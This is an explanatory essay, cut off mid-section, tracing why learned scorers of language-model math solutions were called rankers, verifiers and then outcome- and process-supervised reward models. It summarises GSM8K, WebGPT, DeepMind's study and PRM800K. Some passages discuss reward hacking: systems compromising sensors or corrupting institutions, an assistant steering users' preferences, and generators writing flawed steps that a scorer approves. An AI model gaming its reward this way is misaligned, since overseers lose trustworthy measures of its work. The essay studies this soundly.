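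The token-level scores that Liu and colleagues published are more direct evidence for the heuristics. In one problem, a driver has used 4 gallons of petrol to travel 100 miles and wants to know how far she can go on a full tank of 12 gallons. One program calculates that the car travels 25 miles per gallon, multiplies this by the 8 gallons left and adds the 100 miles already driven, for a correct total of 300. The verifier's final score was right, but its scores at earlier tokens made little sense to a human reader. Liu and colleagues suspected that their verifier relied on patterns peculiar to the generator's writing, which might not apply to other solutions. Some of what a verifier learned did apply to another generator's solutions. A verifier trained on the 350-million-parameter generator's solutions raised the largest generator to 78.1%, almost as high as the 78.3% from a verifier of the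 same size trained on the largest generator's own solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues contrasted coarse heuristics with "a more thorough form of verification". The wording implies that they counted scoring by heuristics as a less thorough form of verification. A proof checker that accepted steps because they resembled those in successful proofs would not be a verifier in the logicians' sense.

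## Why a learned scorer was called a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues do not explain why they chose the word "verifier". They introduce verifiers as models that judge whether a solution is correct, as does OpenAI's announcement, which Cobbe wrote with Vineet Kosaraju and John Schulman. None of the authors seems to have explained the name elsewhere. In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, Schulman talked at length about learned scorers without mentioning verifiers. Any account of the team's reasons is therefore an inference from what they wrote, who they worked with and what other researchers called similar models.

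The people who chose the name "verifier" have left no recollection of why, but Nathan Lambert recalls how his team named a later method, "RL with Verifiable Rewards", in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The method trains a model with automatic checks in place of a reward model, and the team first planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert adds that the two phrases differ slightly in meaning, because a program can check some tasks, such as writing code, that have no single right answer.

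### Other names for the same kind of model

One obvious alternative was "ranker". *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (Nichols, Gao and Gomez, 2020) used that name for part of a game in which a person and a computer take turns adding sentences to a story. On the computer's turn, a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, writes several possible sentences. The ranker, a second copy of GPT-2 with an extra layer that outputs a number, scores each one, and the game uses the highest-scoring sentence.

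The ranker learned from people's choices. Online workers wrote 2,200 stories with the system, and on each of the system's turns they chose from ten continuations. One of the ten was a decoy of random words, such as "Welcomed stronger if steepest ecstatic an suitable finished of oh". If a worker picked a decoy, the researchers discarded the story.

The ranker turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding 5 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores show which sentence people would probably prefer, but not whether any sentence is good.

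In September 2021, a month before the GSM8K paper, *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) used the same name for a scorer of math solutions, which were written as formulas. In one problem, 12 workers finish a project in 25 days, and the task is to find how many would finish it in 20. The reference solution is 25 × 12 / 20, which gives 15. The team had a language model write ten formulas for each training problem. A program then calculated each result and labelled the formula correct if it matched the reference result. The scorer learned to predict these labels, and at test time the system returned the formula with the highest score.

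Shen and colleagues also created near misses by altering the reference formulas. They added an operation, replaced a number or operator, deleted a number, or swapped the two sides of an operation. In the example, swapping the sides of the division gives 20 / (25 × 12), which is wrong, but swapping the sides of the multiplication gives 12 × 25 / 20, which is still right. The program therefore recalculated every altered formula before labelling it.

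On Math23K, a collection of 23,162 Chinese math problems, the system solved 85.4%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier system. Only part of that gain came from the ranker, because the team's own language model solved 80.8% without it. The generator and the ranker shared one network, and training them together raised the generator's own accuracy by 2.6 points. The ranker's choices among the candidates added the remaining two points or so.

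Cobbe and colleagues described the storytelling method as similar to theirs and wrote that their work had "many fundamental similarities" with that of Shen's team. They also listed the differences: their solutions were in ordinary language, their generator and verifier were separate networks, and they had shown that verification benefits more from extra training data than fine-tuning does. None of these differences changes what the score means, so none explains the new name. They also used "rank" as a verb, and wrote of choosing the solution "ranked highest by the verifier".

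### Correctness instead of preference

The team may have wanted a word for a scorer that predicts whether a solution is correct, rather than whether people like it. Their next project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), is a useful comparison. It appeared two months after the GSM8K paper, and six of that paper's twelve authors, including Cobbe and Schulman, worked on it. *WebGPT* trained GPT-3 to search the web and write answers, with references, to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and it used best-of-N selection.

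To train the scorer, Nakano and colleagues showed people two answers to the same question and asked which was better. They used about 16,000 of these comparisons. The scorer gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and to 88% if A leads by 2. As in the storytelling game, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The best version of the system wrote 64 answers and returned the one with the highest score. People preferred that answer to a single answer from the same language model 68% of the time.

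Nakano and colleagues called this scorer a "reward model", and Schulman called it "a reward model or a preference model" in the TalkRL interview. In the GSM8K paper, by contrast, a score of 0.9 means an estimated 90% chance that the solution is correct, regardless of the other candidates. OpenAI's announcement describes verifiers as trained to identify which solutions, "if any", are correct. Scores learned only from comparisons can't show that none of the candidates is good enough.

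The table shows how five teams named their scorers between 2020 and 2021.

| Team | Name of the scorer | What it scores | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and Sutskever | Value function | Goals in a proof search | Whether the search proved the goal |
| Nichols and colleagues | Ranker | Sentences for a story | People's choices among ten |
| Shen and colleagues | Ranker | Formulas | Whether the result was right |
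| Cobbe and colleagues | Verifier | Worked solutions | Whether the final answer was right |
| Nakano and colleagues | Reward model | Answers with references | People's choices between two |

Researchers in general did not name scorers by the type of label. They used "ranker" for scorers of both preferences and correctness, and they had three different names for scorers of success or correctness. The OpenAI team could still have named its own scorers by label type, but there are other possible explanations for why it called the GSM8K scorer a "verifier" and the WebGPT scorer a "reward model". Nakano and colleagues adapted the WebGPT method from Stiennon and colleagues, who already used the term "reward model". The WebGPT team also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, whereas the GSM8K team used its score only to choose among finished solutions. In addition, the people comparing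 WebGPT answers had to consider factual accuracy as well as coherence and usefulness, so their labels were not purely a matter of taste.

OpenAI researchers called scorers of correctness "reward models" in 2023, so the term was not reserved for preferences by then. A draft or memo from 2021 could show whether it was reserved for them at the time, especially if the team had discussed using a verifier's score as a training reward. If they still called it a verifier in that role, they probably named it for its labels rather than its use. A switch to "reward model" would suggest the opposite. For now, the focus on correctness is the most likely explanation, because it fits both the team's own description of verifiers and the change of name in WebGPT.

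### Checking as an easier task

Cobbe and colleagues gave two general reasons for expecting verifiers to work. One was "inherent optionality", meaning the system can choose among many candidates, and the other was "verification being a simpler task than generation in general". In its announcement, OpenAI claimed only that verification is "often" simpler.

The second reason resembles the distinction in complexity theory between finding a solution and checking one. If the team had this distinction in mind, "verifier" was the natural word. The other two teams that used rankers gave different reasons. Nichols and colleagues wanted better sentences without the extra memory a larger language model needs, and could adjust the amount of computation by changing the number of candidates. Shen and colleagues argued that ordinary training does not teach a model to tell a correct formula from one with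 a small mistake. Neither team argued that checking is easier than solving, and neither called its scorer a "verifier".

This pattern is only weak evidence about the choice of name. Cobbe and colleagues cite no work on complexity theory, and the idea that checking is easier than solving is familiar without it. They already used "verification" for the whole method, so they may have chosen the name first and argued that verification was simpler afterward.

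The comparison with complexity theory also has a weakness. In the subset sum problem, the rule for a correct answer is known, and the problem is hard because there are so many possible selections. The cookie problem is nearly the opposite. A program can quickly list all 7,680 formulas that use the numbers 4, 2, 12 and 16 once each with the four basic operations. The hard part is recognising which ones describe Beth's cookies, and nobody has written down a general rule for that.

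The verifier has to learn what counts as correct from labelled examples. Learning that the cookie problem calls for multiplying the batches by the dozens takes much of the same ability as solving the problem. Checking the arithmetic in a finished solution is easier than planning the solution, but a calculator already handled most of the arithmetic in the GSM8K system.

When there are many candidate solutions, a scorer that only partly distinguishes correct ones from wrong ones can still help, even if judging a solution is no easier than solving the problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 solutions are correct, and a scorer approves 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It approves 16 of each, so a random choice from the approved solutions is right half the time, compared with 20% of the time for a random choice from all 100.

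The example also shows why it is hard to compare the difficulty of the two tasks. The generator gets 20 of the 100 solutions right and the scorer makes the right decision on 80, but a useless scorer that rejected every solution would also be right on 80.

Two of the GSM8K results fit the complexity-theory sense of "verifier" poorly. On small training sets, the verifier had not learned enough to help, whereas a subset sum checker needs no training. Accuracy also fell with more than about 400 candidates, but in complexity theory trying more certificates can never make the result worse, because the verifier never accepts a wrong one.

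Some of the same researchers soon worked on a task where answers were hard to check. Nakano and colleagues made their system collect references because judging an answer's accuracy without them required "difficult and subjective" research. Schulman said in the TalkRL interview that comparing two answers might take half an hour even with references. He also expected people to find it harder to give useful feedback as models took on more technical work, and he was exploring using a second model to point out flaws to the human judge.

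References work somewhat like certificates. A reader can compare a claim with the quoted passage instead of researching it from scratch, but must still decide whether the source is trustworthy and supports the claim. The steps in a GSM8K solution help in the same way. Checking is easier when an answer comes with evidence the checker knows how to assess, which is a narrower claim than the GSM8K paper's.

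Dated notes could show whether the argument came before the name. Finding out whether judging solutions is easier to learn than writing them would take an experiment. The GSM8K comparison doesn't answer that question, because verification also benefited from many extra samples, both in training and at test time. A fairer test would separate the benefit of those samples from the difficulty of judging.

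### An existing term in machine learning

The team may also have used "verifier" because machine learning researchers already applied the word to trained models, as Hu and colleagues did with their "answer verifier". Readers used to this vocabulary would not have found it strange that a verifier could make mistakes.

Nothing directly shows that the GSM8K team took the word from earlier work of this kind. Their reference list includes none of it, and the earlier methods they compare with theirs are the two that used rankers. A missing citation proves little, though, because researchers rarely cite a source for an ordinary word.

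The answer verifier also had a different purpose, since it helped determine whether to answer at all, while the GSM8K verifier only selected among candidates, as the rankers did. The older usage can explain why "verifier" seemed acceptable, but not why the team preferred it to a more precise word. Earlier drafts or messages in which the team compared its scorer with an answer verifier or a fact-checking system would make the connection more convincing.

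### Formal proof at the same company

OpenAI researchers had also been working with formal verifiers. In Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f, a language model proposed steps and a verifier checked them. Polu and Sutskever thanked Harri Edwards and Yura Burda, among others, for inspiring many of the ideas in GPT-f, and Schulman for reading drafts of the paper. A year later, Schulman co-wrote the GSM8K paper, which thanks Edwards and Burda for "many insightful conversations". Schulman, at least, had therefore read about GPT-f's use of a verifier before the GSM8K paper came out.

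The name may have come from a loose comparison with proof assistants. A proof assistant's kernel could not check a solution written in English, so the GSM8K team trained a model to do a similar job. On this account, they called the model a verifier because it filled the checker's role, although it could not guarantee that a solution was correct.

In the GPT-f paper, Polu and Sutskever reserved "verifier" for the kernel and called their learned scorer a "value function". Someone following their vocabulary would have called the GSM8K scorer a value function too. Cobbe and colleagues did use that phrase for the token-level version, but they could have taken it from reinforcement learning, where it was a standard term. They didn't cite the GPT-f paper, although it was recent work on language models and mathematics from the same company.

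Similar wording is weak evidence of influence. Polu and Sutskever wrote that training a value function lets a model learn from its errors, and OpenAI's announcement described verifiers as "models that learn from their mistakes". But Shen and colleagues, at Peking University and Huawei, also wrote that their model learned from its own mistakes.

Cobbe and colleagues also thank a Leo Gao for feedback in their acknowledgements, and a researcher of that name co-wrote the storytelling paper with two others. If he was the same person, the team had a similar personal link to a paper that used "ranker", but they did not adopt that name. The acknowledgements show only that the people involved knew one another's work. Edwards, Burda or Schulman may remember whether anyone compared the new scorer to GPT-f's kernel when choosing a name.

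## Outcome-supervised and process-supervised reward models, 2022 and 2023

The second set of names came out of an AI safety discussion about whether people should train AI systems on the results they achieve or on the steps they take. Polu and Sutskever had already used "outcome objective" in 2020 for labels that record whether a proof search succeeded, but the contrast between "outcome" and "process" was new.

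### The case for supervising process

In April 2022, Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued for supervising process in a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun, "Supervise process, not outcomes" (Ought, 2022). The post places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome end, developers optimise a whole system for its final results. At the process end, they divide a task into parts that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

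One argument for process supervision is that some outcomes arrive too late to train on. For example, it is hard to train a system on the consequences of a vaccine several decades from now. If people can break such a forecast into short steps and judge each one, they don't need to wait for the outcome.

Ought's other reason for favouring process supervision is safety. Developers can't write down a goal such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so they measure something simpler that usually goes along with what they want. A system optimised for that measurement has an incentive to raise it by any available means. Ought's examples are compromising sensors and corrupting institutions, and it expects the problem to grow as systems become more capable. If people instead approve each step because they understand why it is a good one, and never use the final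 measurement in training, the system has no incentive to manipulate it.

The lucky cookie solution, which passes the answer check, is a small and harmless case of the same problem.

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that process-based systems might not prevail, because developers can almost always improve any single measure by optimising the whole system for it. This approach had already replaced more structured systems in image recognition and language processing. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might stay that way by rejecting changes that made its parts harder to understand. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asked why its operators would build in that rule when they faced strong pressure to optimise for results. That pressure would be much weaker if supervising the steps also produced better results, and DeepMind and OpenAI soon tested this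 on math problems.

The post credits any new ideas mainly to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind and Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning rewards from human preferences. Uesato also commented on a draft. Seven months later, Uesato and colleagues credited the distinction to informal discussion and blog posts, and cited this post. Uesato had therefore helped shape the vocabulary before his team used it in research on math problems.

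### Step scores under the older name

*On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners* (Li, Lin and colleagues, June 2022) kept the term "verifier" for a scorer that judges steps, calling it a "step-aware verifier". The team, from Peking University and Microsoft, had a language model write 100 solutions to each problem, using five prompts with different worked examples. A second, much smaller model scored the solutions, and the system added up the scores of those that reached each final answer.

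Li and colleagues labeled steps without human annotators. They assumed that every step was correct in a solution that reached the right final answer. When the final answer was wrong, they compared the solution's intermediate results with those of correct solutions to the same problem. In their example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A wrong solution adds 3 and 4 to get 7, then multiplies 7 by 2 and answers $14. A correct solution also starts with 3 + 4 = 7, so the method labels the first step correct and the second incorrect.

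Matching numbers can give the wrong label. A correct solution to the cookie problem might start with 4 × 12 = 48 and then double the result to get 96. The wrong solution also starts with 4 × 12 = 48 but treats 48 as the total number of cookies. The method would label that step correct because the numbers match.

The step labels made little difference. On GSM8K, they raised accuracy from 30.6% to 30.9% with the weakest of three language models and from 68.9% to 70.2% with the next, but lowered it from 82.3% to 81.5% with the strongest. On a set of common-sense questions, the gains were 0.6 to 1.1 points. The team suspected that information about single steps was less useful on GSM8K with the strongest model because its solutions were already good enough.

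Li and colleagues also used "verifier" for other people's scorers, including the one that Shen and colleagues had called a ranker. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) added the word to the title when they published the work at a conference in July 2023. The new title was *Making Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*.

Ought wrote of supervising process when it discussed training and safety, but it still used the older name, "verifier", for a program that checks steps. Its *Checking reasoning steps*, an undated programming tutorial that cites the GSM8K paper, builds a verifier by asking a language model whether each step of a solution is correct. In the tutorial's example, the problem about Beth's cookies, the model gave the four steps of a correct solution probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83.

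### Two kinds of reward model

In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues treated "reward model" and "verifier" as names for the same thing. They introduced reward models by citing the 2017 work on human preferences, and added "also known as verifiers", citing the GSM8K paper. They divided reward models into two kinds according to their training labels. In both kinds, a language model learns to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution.

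- In an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), the label after every step records whether the solution's final answer matched the reference answer.
- In a process-supervised reward model (PRM), the label after each step records whether all the steps so far are correct.

A fourth cookie solution shows the difference. It starts correctly but uses 10 for a dozen, so its final answer is 5 cookies per person.

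| Solution | Steps | ORM labels | PRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 2 = 8; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | correct, correct, correct | correct, correct, correct |
| Dozen taken as ten | 4 × 2 = 8; 8 × 10 = 80; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | incorrect, incorrect, incorrect | correct, incorrect, incorrect |
| Wrong | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | incorrect, incorrect | incorrect, incorrect |
| Lucky | 4 + 2 = 6 | correct | incorrect |

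The division 80 ÷ 16 = 5 is right as arithmetic, but its PRM label is "incorrect" because an earlier step was wrong.

A program can produce all the ORM labels from the reference answers. For the PRM labels, the DeepMind team paid people to find the first major mistake in each solution, with the reference solution beside it. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Only 21 of 91 applicants passed the qualifying test, which required finding the mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team had first asked annotators to rewrite the faulty step as well, but found it too hard to explain precisely what counted as a suitable correction. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the team had 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

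Uesato and colleagues considered the older terms "strong" and "weak" supervision inadequate because feedback on a single step can still depend on outcomes. Researchers often call supervision strong if it covers the intermediate steps. But a person could approve the step 4 × 2 = 8 either because it is sound or because solutions that start this way usually reach the right answer.

The work of Li's team illustrates this ambiguity. Its labels apply to single steps, but the method derives them from the final answers of other solutions. Uesato and colleagues describe the approach in their text as similar to their own PRM, with a heuristic in place of human judgment, but their results table lists Li's best system as "Few-shot, ORM reranking", where "few-shot" refers to the worked examples in the prompt. The description is probably accurate for that score, since the strongest language model had done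 better on GSM8K without the step labels.

The same table lists the GSM8K system of 2021 as "SFT, ORM reranking". SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training of the generator on human solutions. Cobbe and colleagues called their scorer a verifier and never used the term ORM, but the table does not mention the original name.

### The comparison on GSM8K

For their main comparison, Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters on the human solutions in GSM8K. They generated 96 solutions to each test problem and tried three ways of choosing among them. One was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a scorer. The second used an ORM, and the third used a PRM. The "trace error" is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

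| Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both scorers were a large improvement on voting, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. The gap in final-answer error is about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The trace errors come from 200 solutions per system, so 4.4% and 3.5% are roughly nine and seven flawed solutions. The annotators also disagreed about many of these. The ORM's trace error is 0.6% if a mistake counts only when both annotators found one, and 8.3% if one annotator is enough. The PRM's range is similar, 0.5% to 6.5%.

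The names also make the two scorers sound more different than they were. Because it had so few annotated solutions, the team started the PRM as a copy of the trained ORM and then trained it further on the step labels. The team had trained the ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. The experiment therefore compared outcome labels alone with outcome labels plus a small number of process labels. When the team replaced the human labels with Li's heuristic, the final-answer error was 15.9%, slightly worse than with either scorer in the table.

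Uesato and colleagues also used their scorers in reinforcement learning. In one version, the generator wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, the ORM picked the best, and the team trained the generator on those. In another, the generator wrote 96 candidates for each step and the PRM picked one, until the solution was complete. The ORM version had a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the PRM version. For this team, "reward model" described the scorer's function, since its scores determined what the generator learned to imitate.

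The safety argument partly motivated the study, but GSM8K was a poor test of it. In math, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong too, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward sound steps. The team found that the ORM's predictions matched the step labels more often than the outcome labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues expected a wider gap between outcome and process supervision in other areas. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

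### The GSM8K team changes its terms

Six months later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman, who had co-written the GSM8K paper, adopted the new names in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared the two kinds of supervision on harder problems. Their co-authors included Sutskever, who had used "verifier" only for the kernel in the GPT-f paper, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper on human preferences.

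"Let's Verify Step by Step" keeps the verb "verify" in its title but uses the term "reward models" throughout the text. The noun "verifier" appears only three times, once in the bibliography, in the title of the GSM8K paper, and twice in an appendix. There, Lightman and colleagues call the training setup for their ORM "identical" to that of the token-level verifiers of 2021, apart from a few details. For example, they left out the second task of predicting the next token of a solution, which Cobbe and colleagues had found helpful.

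The verifier of 2021 and the ORM of 2023 are therefore the same kind of model, built in part by the same people. Lightman and colleagues chose not to do reinforcement learning and used their reward models only for best-of-N selection, as the GSM8K team had done with its verifier. So they did not reserve the term "reward model" for scorers used in training.

Lightman and colleagues also applied the term to older work. Their introduction cites the storytelling ranker, the ranker of Shen and colleagues and the GSM8K verifier as reward models used to search among candidates. In less than two years, Li's paper had called Shen and colleagues' ranker a verifier, and Lightman's had called it a reward model.

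Lightman and colleagues do not explain the change. The simplest explanation is that they were following up on the DeepMind study. They adopted its distinction between two kinds of supervision, used a similar method, and thanked Uesato and his co-author Francis Song for feedback. Keeping "verifier" would have made the two papers harder to compare. Leike had worked on reward models for years, so his involvement may also have mattered, but that is a guess.

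### PRM800K

The OpenAI team used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and workers from the data-labelling company Scale judged the steps. OpenAI publicly released the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. DeepMind had trained its PRM on fewer than 10,000 step labels.

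The workers marked each step as positive if it was correct, reasonable and made progress towards the solution, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They used a neutral label for doubtful cases, such as a subtly misleading step, and for correct steps that made no progress. When scoring solutions, the team usually counted neutral steps as correct. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, the workers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method.

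Most randomly chosen mistakes are obvious and are of little use for training a scorer. The team therefore preferred to show the workers "convincing" wrong-answer solutions, meaning ones that the current PRM rated highly. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. The team retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process ten times. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

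In this main phase, the workers stopped at the first negative step. This saved effort and made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because both kinds of label showed whether a solution contained a mistake, and the process labels added only the location of the first one.

### From step scores to a solution score

A PRM gives a separate score to each step, but best-of-N selection needs a single score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues use the estimated probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the step scores. For a solution whose four steps score 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97, this gives

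0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.55

The multiplication follows from a basic rule of probability. The chance that two steps are both correct is the chance that the first is correct, times the chance that the second is correct given that the first is. Because the labels stop at the first mistake, the PRM learns to judge each step in solutions that are correct up to that point, as the rule requires.

The team also tried using the lowest step score, which is 0.60 in this example. This can change the ranking. A second solution with four steps that each score 0.85 has a product of about 0.52 and a minimum of 0.85, so it ranks below the first solution by product but above it by minimum. In practice the choice hardly mattered. Using the product solved 78.2% of the test problems and using the minimum solved 77.6%, a difference of three problems out of 500.

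Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with ten steps gets 0.60 and one with twenty gets 0.36. The effect is stronger in Ought's tutorial, where the four step probabilities for the correct cookie solution multiply to 0.18. A low product does no harm in best-of-N selection as long as the other candidates score lower. But it gives no reason to trust the answer, and the tutorial asks how checking many uncertain steps could make anyone confident in a conclusion.

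### Results on harder problems

The team tested its scorers on 500 MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The solution with the highest PRM score had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more candidates, as the GSM8K verifier's had, but the PRM's did not.

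Some MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, so Lightman and colleagues also used exam questions published after that data was assembled. These came from the AP exams, which test American high-school students on first-year university material, and from the AMC10 and AMC12, which are high-school math contests. Each method chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
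|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the four rows add up to 234. The larger number is probably right, because the PRM's overall score of 72.9% matches the average of its four exam scores weighted by number of questions.

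The PRM did best on every exam. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, beat the ORM, a new name for the 2021 verifier, on all three AP exams. The ORM did better than majority voting overall only because of the contest problems.

These results don't show that the process labels alone made the difference. The ORM had learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, and its training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's. The PRM had learned from solutions chosen because they were hard to judge. To remove these differences, the team trained a series of smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Human labels for so many solutions would have cost too much, so the large PRM did the labelling. It labelled the solutions in two of three ways:

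- Process supervision used the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- One kind of outcome supervision gave the whole solution a single label, "correct" if the large PRM accepted every step.
- The other kind of outcome supervision used the answer check.

Process supervision did best with every amount of training data. Among the outcome labels, those from the large PRM worked noticeably better than those from the answer check, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A weakness of the experiment is that the large PRM makes mistakes, and the smaller models would have learned some of them. But these mistakes affect both its process labels and its outcome labels, so they don't easily explain why the process labels worked better.

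The experiment also broadened the meaning of "outcome". In the DeepMind paper, an outcome label depends on the final answer, but here it can also be a single judgment of the whole solution based on its steps. The answer check would label the lucky cookie solution correct, while a large PRM that detected the bad step would label it incorrect. Lightman and colleagues would call both labels outcome supervision. They considered the PRM's version the more relevant comparison because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning, but they left the choice to readers.

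### Why the two studies disagreed

DeepMind had found almost no difference between an ORM and a PRM, while OpenAI found a large one. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results to the amount of process supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a small number of solutions with process labels gave about the same accuracy as a large number with outcome labels. DeepMind had made roughly that comparison, with process labels on 1,560 solutions and outcome labels on hundreds of thousands. When both sets were large, process supervision gave higher accuracy.

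The explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different language models and different problems. The OpenAI team describes a separate reason why harder problems may favour process labels. If most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, the label "incorrect" carries little information, while a label that marks the first mistake still carries a good deal. DeepMind's PRM also started as a copy of its ORM, which would have made the two scorers more alike. Rerunning OpenAI's small-scale experiment on GSM8K would show how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data.

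### What the new names added and dropped

The name "verifier" does not indicate how researchers trained the scorer. Li's step-aware verifier and the GSM8K verifier learned from different labels, and readers had to consult each paper to find out which. The terms "outcome-supervised" and "process-supervised" describe the source of the labels, which made it easier to ask which source worked better. These terms do not always identify the source, however, because DeepMind's PRM had mixed training and OpenAI used a second kind of outcome label.

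The new names also connected math scorers to research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In that field, a reward is something a system may learn to obtain in unwanted ways. Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's post when they call process supervision "inherently safer". They add that safer methods often make a system perform worse, a drawback known as an alignment tax, and that in their results the tax was negative. This partly answers the commenter who expected developers to optimise for results, because the method Ought preferred for safety also gave better results.

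Their experiments support the claim about performance much better than the claim about safety. Because they didn't train a generator on the PRM's scores, they could not observe whether a generator would learn to exploit those scores. Ought's argument also relied on people who understand each step. A PRM replaces those people with a model that imitates their judgments, and a generator trained on its scores might learn to write incorrect steps that the PRM scores highly.

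The term "reward model" also doesn't imply that the scorer checks correctness, since it applies equally well to a scorer of people's preferences. Readers are therefore less likely to expect a guarantee from an "ORM" than from a "verifier". But the older name did indicate that the scorer was supposed to judge correctness. Researchers later shortened the names to "outcome reward model" and "process reward model".

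Lightman and colleagues dropped the noun "verifier" but still suggested that their reward model verifies solutions, both in the title "Let's Verify Step by Step" and in an appendix comment on a sample solution, which states that "the reward model verifies each step". The appendix also includes four solutions with mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls have the colour she gave him, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The solution counts only one of the two and answers 1/6, and the PRM accepted it.

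## What an outcome score and a process score predict

The terms "outcome-supervised" and "process-supervised" describe how researchers trained a scorer, not what its scores mean. Partway through a solution, a score can estimate either of two probabilities:

- Correctness so far is the probability that every step already written is correct.
- Chance of success is the probability that the solution will end in the right answer once the generator finishes it.

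If q is the problem and s₁, …, sₜ are the steps so far, these are

P(s₁, …, sₜ are all correct | q) and P(the final answer is right | q, s₁, …, sₜ)

Correctness so far depends only on the problem and the steps. Chance of success also depends on the generator.

A partial solution can be correct so far and still be unlikely to reach the right answer. In an invented example, a weak generator starts with "Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies", which is correct. It then usually fails to convert dozens into cookies, divides 8 by 16 and answers 0.5. If only 2 of 10 continuations reach the right answer of 6, the chance of success is about 0.2, although correctness so far is close to 1.

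Suppose another generator starts with "Beth bakes 4 × 12 = 48 cookies", which is wrong because each batch is two dozen. It often corrects the mistake by doubling 48 to 96, then finishes correctly. If 7 of 10 continuations reach the correct answer, 6, the chance of success is about 0.7, even though correctness so far is close to 0. A teacher marking the work would care about correctness so far, but the chance of success is more useful for a program that decides which unfinished solution to continue.

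Uesato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a generator choosing each step by its ORM score would maximise the estimated probability of eventually reaching the right answer, while one choosing by PRM score would maximise the estimated probability that the steps so far are correct. Their annotators did have to look ahead to some extent, though, because they also marked a step as a mistake if the solver would have to undo it later.

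### The agreement test

The DeepMind team's ORM behaved more like a PRM than its training labels would suggest. Across 913 steps in 162 solutions, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a scorer to learn than working out the final answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. On math problems, a scorer that learns to recognise correct steps will still predict most outcomes correctly.

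Part of the gap could have a simpler cause. In the cookie solution that uses 10 for a dozen, the first step, 4 × 2 = 8, is correct, but its outcome label is "incorrect" because of the later mistake. If most solutions that begin this way succeed, a scorer that perfectly estimates the chance of success will give the step a high score, which matches the step label but not the outcome label. The team found similar results at the last step, where this can't happen because nothing remains to be written, and that makes their own explanation more convincing.

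They warn that the result may hold only for math, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, and that it may depend on how much harder the answer is to compute without the written steps.

### An outcome scorer as a value model

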